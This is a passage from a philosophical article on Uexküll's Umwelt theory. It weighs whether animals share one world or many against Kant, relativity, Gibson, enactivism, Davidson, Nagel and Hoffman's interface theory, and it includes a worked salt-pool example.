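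Brentari cites two facts about humans as objections to Uexküll. One is that Umwelten vary greatly among humans. Uexküll pointed to similar variety within animal species. For example, guide dogs learn what matters to a blind person, and some birds become attached to people. Brentari replies that human influence changed the animals in both cases.

Even if human variety is exceptional, that doesn't prove that humans are open to the world. A species could have a million different Umwelten with every member still confined to its own. People's ability to move between Umwelten matters more. The forester can learn from the little girl where she sees a face in the oak, and she can learn to estimate how much timber the tree contains.

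The other fact is that humans study the Umwelten of other species. As far as anyone knows, no other animal takes a theoretical interest in how the world appears to a different kind of creature. A chimpanzee that keeps track of what its rival has seen does something related, but only to get food. Brentari adds that even if a universal science is an illusion, Uexküll would still have to explain why only humans pursue it.

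The discovery of ultraviolet light is evidence against a fixed enclosure. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they discovered it through its effect on silver chloride and later found that bees respond to it. On Ay and Löhr's definition, an agent's Umwelt includes every difference that its actions can bring to its senses. If those actions include building an ultraviolet detector, ultraviolet light belongs to the human Umwelt, and each new instrument can extend that Umwelt.

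People still need evidence in a form their senses can detect, so an ultraviolet photograph of a flower has to show its hidden markings in visible colours.

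## Whether there is one world or many

A person looking at an ultraviolet photograph of a flower and a bee landing on that flower have very different experiences of it. Most people would add that there is only one flower. Uexküll sometimes wrote as if he agreed and sometimes as if he didn't, partly because he never separated three claims:

- Animals perceive different parts of one world.
- Animals live in different experienced worlds.
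- There is no world common to all subjects.

Animals could perceive different parts of one world and also experience it differently. Corris combines these ideas when she writes that humans and honeybees share a physical world although their perceived worlds differ drastically. Similarly, if one person listens to a football match on the radio and another watches it on television with the sound off, their experiences have almost nothing in common, but there is still one match. Denying a common world is a much stronger claim, because it leaves nothing for the animals to perceive parts of.

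### Where Uexküll makes each claim

Uexküll wrote in a 1910 essay, quoted by Schnödl and Sprenger, that plants and animals are "everywhere surrounded by the same objects as we are". In his 1909 book, he had already given experimenters the task of finding out which parts of an animal's surroundings affect it. These passages describe a single world from which each organism selects.

Other passages are about experience. *Theoretical Biology* states that there are "as many worlds as there are subjects". In a 1938 essay, a Mr Schulz sees the world through his own "sensory glasses" and never gets to know the Umwelt of a Mr Meyer.

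Uexküll also denied outright that there is a common world. The introduction to *Theoretical Biology* says of the world of appearance that "on the far side of that world there is no world at all". In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, he blamed a mistaken view of space and time on the belief in "one and only one world", and added that neither space nor time could exist without a living subject.

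Uexküll probably meant that things have no look, sound or position apart from some subject. He can't have meant that nothing exists outside the subject, because he accepts Helmholtz's unknown external events in the same introduction, and elsewhere he described the universe as consisting of Umwelten that functional cycles join into "a unity we call nature". The narrower claim is easier to defend, since a flower's appearance has to be an appearance to someone, but it is compatible with a single flower that appears in many ways.

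Feiten explains the conflicting statements by distinguishing two points of view. There is one world from the outside, where scientists measure and test, and as many worlds as living subjects from the inside. This interpretation removes much of the contradiction, but it also reduces the denial of a common world to the claim that experiences differ.

Uexküll thought he had an ally in physics. In 1928 he wrote to the theologian Adolf von Harnack that Einstein had destroyed the unified space by taking away its centre, which left only subjective spaces. But relativity gives him little support. Observers who move relative to each other do measure different times and distances between two events. They also agree on the value of

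c²t² − x²

where t is the time between the events, x is the distance and c is the speed of light. Exact rules convert one observer's measurements into the other's. The differences depend on how the observers move, not on their sense organs, so relativity gives a snail and the scientist sitting beside it practically the same space and time.

### Whose seconds?

Uexküll inferred from the tapping experiment that a snail has about four moments a second. He held that clocks measure nothing outside the subject and that objective time is a useful convention. According to Müller, he thought we measure time by marking some of our own moments. A metronome's ticks fill certain moments and leave those between empty, which makes the series countable.

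On this account, a second is a number of human moments. With Brecher's figure of 18, the experiment gives a ratio:

one snail moment = 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 human moments

Müller argues that Uexküll could conclude only that the snail's time moves faster relative to human time. Even the ratio between the two causes problems. If a second simply is 18 human moments, Brecher didn't discover how long a human moment lasts, any more than someone could discover by experiment that a metre has 100 centimetres. To obtain the ratio, the scientist also has to compare the snail's moments and the human ones with the same series of taps. If that series exists only in the scientist's time, the experiment shows how the snail behaves in the scientist's time but nothing about the snail's own time.

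Rocks create a harder problem, because many of them formed before there were any animals. Uexküll could reply that geologists establish these dates within a human Umwelt. But then the human Umwelt includes a past without any subjects, in which time still seems to have passed.

Schnödl and Sprenger restate the difficulty in terms of sets. If the surroundings are a large set of objects and each Umwelt is a subset, a scientist with access to the large set can compare the subsets. If there are only subsets, the scientist would have to leave one Umwelt and enter another to compare them, which Uexküll thought impossible.

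Schnödl and Sprenger find Uexküll on both sides of the question of whether there is one world or many. In one essay he told biologists to walk around all of an animal's functional cycles until the animal stands before them in the middle of its Umwelt, which requires a view from outside. In his 1936 autobiography he described his science as psychology done from the observer's own standpoint. They think this tension can't be resolved within his theory.

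### Solipsism and the harmony of nature

Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists, or that one can know of nothing else. Brentari sees a risk of "species-specific solipsism" in Uexküll's theory, although Uexküll never doubted that other subjects exist. Brentari also reports that David Savan and Thomas Sebeok have written of "semiotic idealism", because the subject never gets beyond its own signs.

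The risk is serious because Uexküll's reason for doubting a common world also counts against other Umwelten. The biologist encounters the snail only as a moving brown shape, which belongs to the biologist's Umwelt just as the stick does. If that is a reason to deny that the stick exists independently, it is also a reason to deny that the snail has a point of view. Someone who says there are many worlds with nothing in common is therefore claiming to know about more than one of them.

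Uexküll answered by appealing to the harmony of nature. As Müller explains, he believed that an immaterial principle behind appearances arranges nature according to a plan, so that different subjects' Umwelten are not too dissimilar. Because a spider spins a web suited to flies before it has met one, Uexküll concluded that the spider must itself be "fly-like". By the same reasoning, humans must have something snail-like in them, which is supposed to justify our estimates of how a snail perceives time.

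Müller finds that this reply conflicts with Kant's view that we can't know what things in themselves are like, because saying that something among them coordinates spiders with flies says a good deal about what they are like. Müller concludes that Uexküll never reconciled his debt to Kant with his vitalism, the belief that physical processes alone can't explain life.

Kant aside, the reply is also weak because a web can fit a fly without the spider knowing anything about how the fly experiences things. Uexküll noted that the threads are too fine for a fly's eye to see, so the web works partly because it is missing from the fly's Umwelt. This kind of harmony may explain how one animal catches another, but it gives a biologist no reason to trust an estimate of how a snail experiences time.

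Brentari suggests replacing the harmony with evolution, a single process that connects all forms of life and their subjective environments. This is an improvement, because common descent gives a reason to expect similarities between species, and fewer between distant relatives. But evolution acts on animals that eat one another and compete for the same food, so a biologist who uses it to connect Umwelten has already accepted a common world.

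### Comparing within the human Umwelt

A more modest reply makes no claim about what lies behind appearances. The stick, the snail and the clock all appear to the biologist, who reports how the snail responds to each rate of tapping. Other people can repeat the test to check the result. Nobody has to leave the human Umwelt to do this, and most research on animal senses could be described this way.

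This is enough for many scientific purposes. It supports the claim that animals respond to different parts of what humans can observe, with or without instruments. It doesn't establish whether the snail experiences anything. It also doesn't support denying that there is a common world, since a scientist who declines to describe such a world hasn't shown that there isn't one.

But if each person has a separate Umwelt, there is no single "human Umwelt" in which a biologist in Hamburg and another in Naples can compare their snails. Scientists who check one another's results need a world that is common at least to them. Kant didn't face this problem, because he thought all human beings give their experience the same basic form. Uexküll tied that form to the individual's body, so he had no guarantee that everyone shares it.

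Discoveries are also a problem for the modest reply. Nobody knew of ultraviolet light before 1801, but bees were presumably using the ultraviolet markings on flowers long before that, when no human Umwelt included them. The simplest explanation is that petals reflected ultraviolet light whether or not anyone could detect it. This is a good reason to think that bees and botanists deal with something neither of them produced, though it doesn't prove that physics describes things as they are in themselves.

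### Gibson's environment and a subset of it

The same question divides two schools of embodied cognition, the study of how thinking depends on the body and its interactions with its surroundings. Ecological psychologists follow James Gibson, who held that animals perceive a real environment directly, without building a mental model of it. Enactivists such as Evan Thompson hold that each organism brings forth a world of its own. Both schools reject the idea that the mind works mainly by manipulating inner representations, and some of their members want to combine the two approaches. Feiten examines two attempts to use Uexküll to do this.

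Gibson thought there is one environment, which "all inhabitants have an equal opportunity to explore". Two animals can't stand in the same place at the same time, but each can move to where the other has been. This shows that a difference in position doesn't create a private world, but it doesn't address differences in sense organs. Someone who leans over a flower where a bee was hovering still won't see the flower's ultraviolet markings. Feiten adds that Gibson asked how animals explore an environment that is already there for them, while Uexküll asked the prior question of how an animal comes to experience any environment at all.

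Edward Baggs and Anthony Chemero (2018) tried to bring the schools together by defining an Umwelt as a "subset of the physical world, considered from the vantage point of an animal". They start with the physical world at every scale, from nanometres to galaxies. A human environment covers only the middle of this range, from millimetres to kilometres and from tenths of a second to decades. Within the habitat of a species, an individual's body, skills and knowledge determine which affordances belong to its own Umwelt.

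Feiten objects that this procedure can't produce meaning. Baggs and Chemero themselves say that the physical world is inherently meaningless and that the environment is not. But Feiten argues that if a set contains no meaning, none of its subsets can either, just as a magnifying glass can't reveal a detail that isn't in the picture.

The objection works only if meaning is something a thing has by itself. A relation to an animal can hold for everything in a subset without holding for everything in the whole. For example, only a few of the keys in a town open a particular door, and a description of those keys that didn't mention the lock would leave out the fact that they open it. Similarly, grass can be food for a cow even though a list of the molecules in grass doesn't mention food. Baggs and Chemero include this relation in their definition with the words "from the vantage point of an animal".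 They would do better to say that physics describes the world without mentioning meaning than to call the world meaningless.

This answers Feiten's objection about meaning but not the one about experience. A key opens a door without experiencing the door, and grass can nourish a cow whether or not the cow tastes it. Feiten's more important complaint is that Baggs and Chemero always look at the animal from outside, so they describe which things are available to it but never how those things seem to it. This criticism is fair if they want their definition to cover Uexküll's constructive sense of Umwelt.

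Feiten's own preference for construction doesn't remove the difficulty. He bases it on the premise that the physicists' world contains no experience. But animals are part of the physical world, and if their experiences are processes in their bodies, that world does contain experience, even if physics textbooks don't discuss it. If experiences are something else, calling them constructed doesn't explain how they arise.

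### Counterpoint in place of Umwelt

Martin Fultot and Michael Turvey (2019) defend Gibson by rejecting the concept of Umwelt. They object that an animal that constructs its own world out of signs deals with representations instead of its surroundings. They instead adopt the idea from Uexküll's 1940 book that living things fit one another like melodies in counterpoint.

Fultot and Turvey explain the difference by contrasting a copy with a fit. A copy preserves the relations in the original and their order. The peg of one cogwheel and the socket of another also correspond, but neither is a copy of the other. They think organisms fit their surroundings in this way. For example, Uexküll wrote that an octopus can have a muscular swimming sac only because water hardly compresses. The octopus pushes itself along by squeezing water out, and the water would resist compression even if there were no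 octopuses.

The charge that Uexküll's theory is representational is partly right. He put signs between the animal and the outside world, an idea Gibson's followers reject. But he denied in 1909 that these signs need to resemble their causes, so an objection to inner copies does not apply to much of his theory.

Feiten doubts that counterpoint can replace the Umwelt. Uexküll's 1940 book still describes subjects as constructing their worlds, so he had not given up his Kantian views, contrary to what Fultot and Turvey suppose. Uexküll would also have said that the resistance of water belongs to the Umwelt of the scientist who studies the octopus. Counterpoint is meant to explain why the octopus suits the sea, which most biologists now explain by natural selection. It does not explain why swimming should feel like anything to an octopus.

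The octopus is still a good example against the claim that there is no common world. Fish, squid and submarines all depend on water being hard to compress, and an animal whose body relied on water being easy to compress would struggle to move, whatever its Umwelt contained.

### Davidson on worlds that nobody could compare

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea that people who organise experience through different concepts may live in different, incomparable worlds. He proposed that having a conceptual scheme means having a language, so two schemes would be completely different only if nobody could translate one language into the other.

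Davidson then asked what reason we could have to believe in a language we can't translate. We would have to think that its speakers say many true things that we can't translate. He argued that we don't understand what it is for sentences in a language to be true apart from translating them. If we can translate some of the language, we do so by assuming that its speakers agree with us about most things. Any differences then show up against that agreement, and we can't sharply separate differences in concepts from differences in opinion. He added that different points of view make sense only if there is a common system of coordinates on which to locate them.

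That last remark applies to Uexküll's snail. Saying that it has four moments in the time a person has 18 places both on one scale, so their Umwelten can't be wholly incomparable. The argument therefore counts against anyone who describes several Umwelten in detail and then denies that they have anything in common.

The best reply is that an Umwelt isn't a language. Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs, so a snail has no sentences for us to translate and no beliefs to compare with ours. It could still experience things in a way we can't imagine. Thomas Nagel made a related objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They couldn't understand the theory of relativity, and one of them might conclude that there was nothing to understand. We know this would be a mistake, so what exists isn't limited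 to what we can translate or conceive.

Nagel's reply defends the claim that animals may have experiences very different from ours. It doesn't support Uexküll's denial of a common world, because Nagel assumes in his example that relativity is true of the nine-year-olds' world as well as ours.

### Hoffman on useful and accurate perception

In *The Case Against Reality* (2019), the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favours perceptions that help an animal survive and reproduce, and that these tend to drive out accurate ones. He compares what we perceive to the icons on a computer screen. A blue, square icon helps the user open a file, although the file is neither blue nor square.

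A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose an animal needs a moderate amount of salt, and pools contain from one to six units with equal probability. The animal can have only two signals. They can divide the pools by how much salt they contain or by how good they are for the animal:

| Salt in the pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to the animal | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
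| Signal for amount | Low | Low | Low | High | High | High |
| Signal for value | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

Each animal chooses between two pools. Low and high pools are worth the same on average, so the signal for amount doesn't help, and the animal gets 16 ÷ 6 = 2.7. With the signal for value, there is at least one good pool in five cases out of nine. A good pool is worth 6 and a bad one is worth 1 on average, so the animal gets

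(5/9 × 6) + (4/9 × 1) = 3.8

Selection would favour the animal that perceives value, but its perception carries information about the world, since a good pool always contains three or four units of salt. The signal groups the pools differently, much as Ay and Löhr's classes group the states of a world. The example therefore supports the claim that animals pick out different features of one world according to their needs.

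Accurate perception also becomes more useful when needs change. If the animal is so short of salt that every extra unit helps, the signal for value becomes useless, because good and bad pools both contain 3.5 units on average. The signal for amount gives an average of 4.25 units. An animal with many changing needs would do best to perceive the amount of salt and work out its value separately. The hermit crab may be in a similar position, since its uses for an anemone change.

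Critics also say Hoffman's argument undermines itself. Biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils and animals, so if perception is unreliable about ordinary objects, we seem to have little reason to trust it about fossils and animals either. Hoffman answers that he needs only the abstract logic of selection, which applies to anything that varies, competes and reproduces. This reply defends his mathematics, but to show that human perception evolved under the conditions in his models, he would need evidence about human ancestors, which people can gather only with their senses.

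If Hoffman is right despite these objections, we have no special reason to think the human Umwelt shows things as they are, which is close to what Uexküll said about scientists. But there could still be a common world. In the example, both kinds of animal drink from the same pools. Hoffman's own theory replaces physical objects with a single network of conscious agents that act on one another, and every subject belongs to it.
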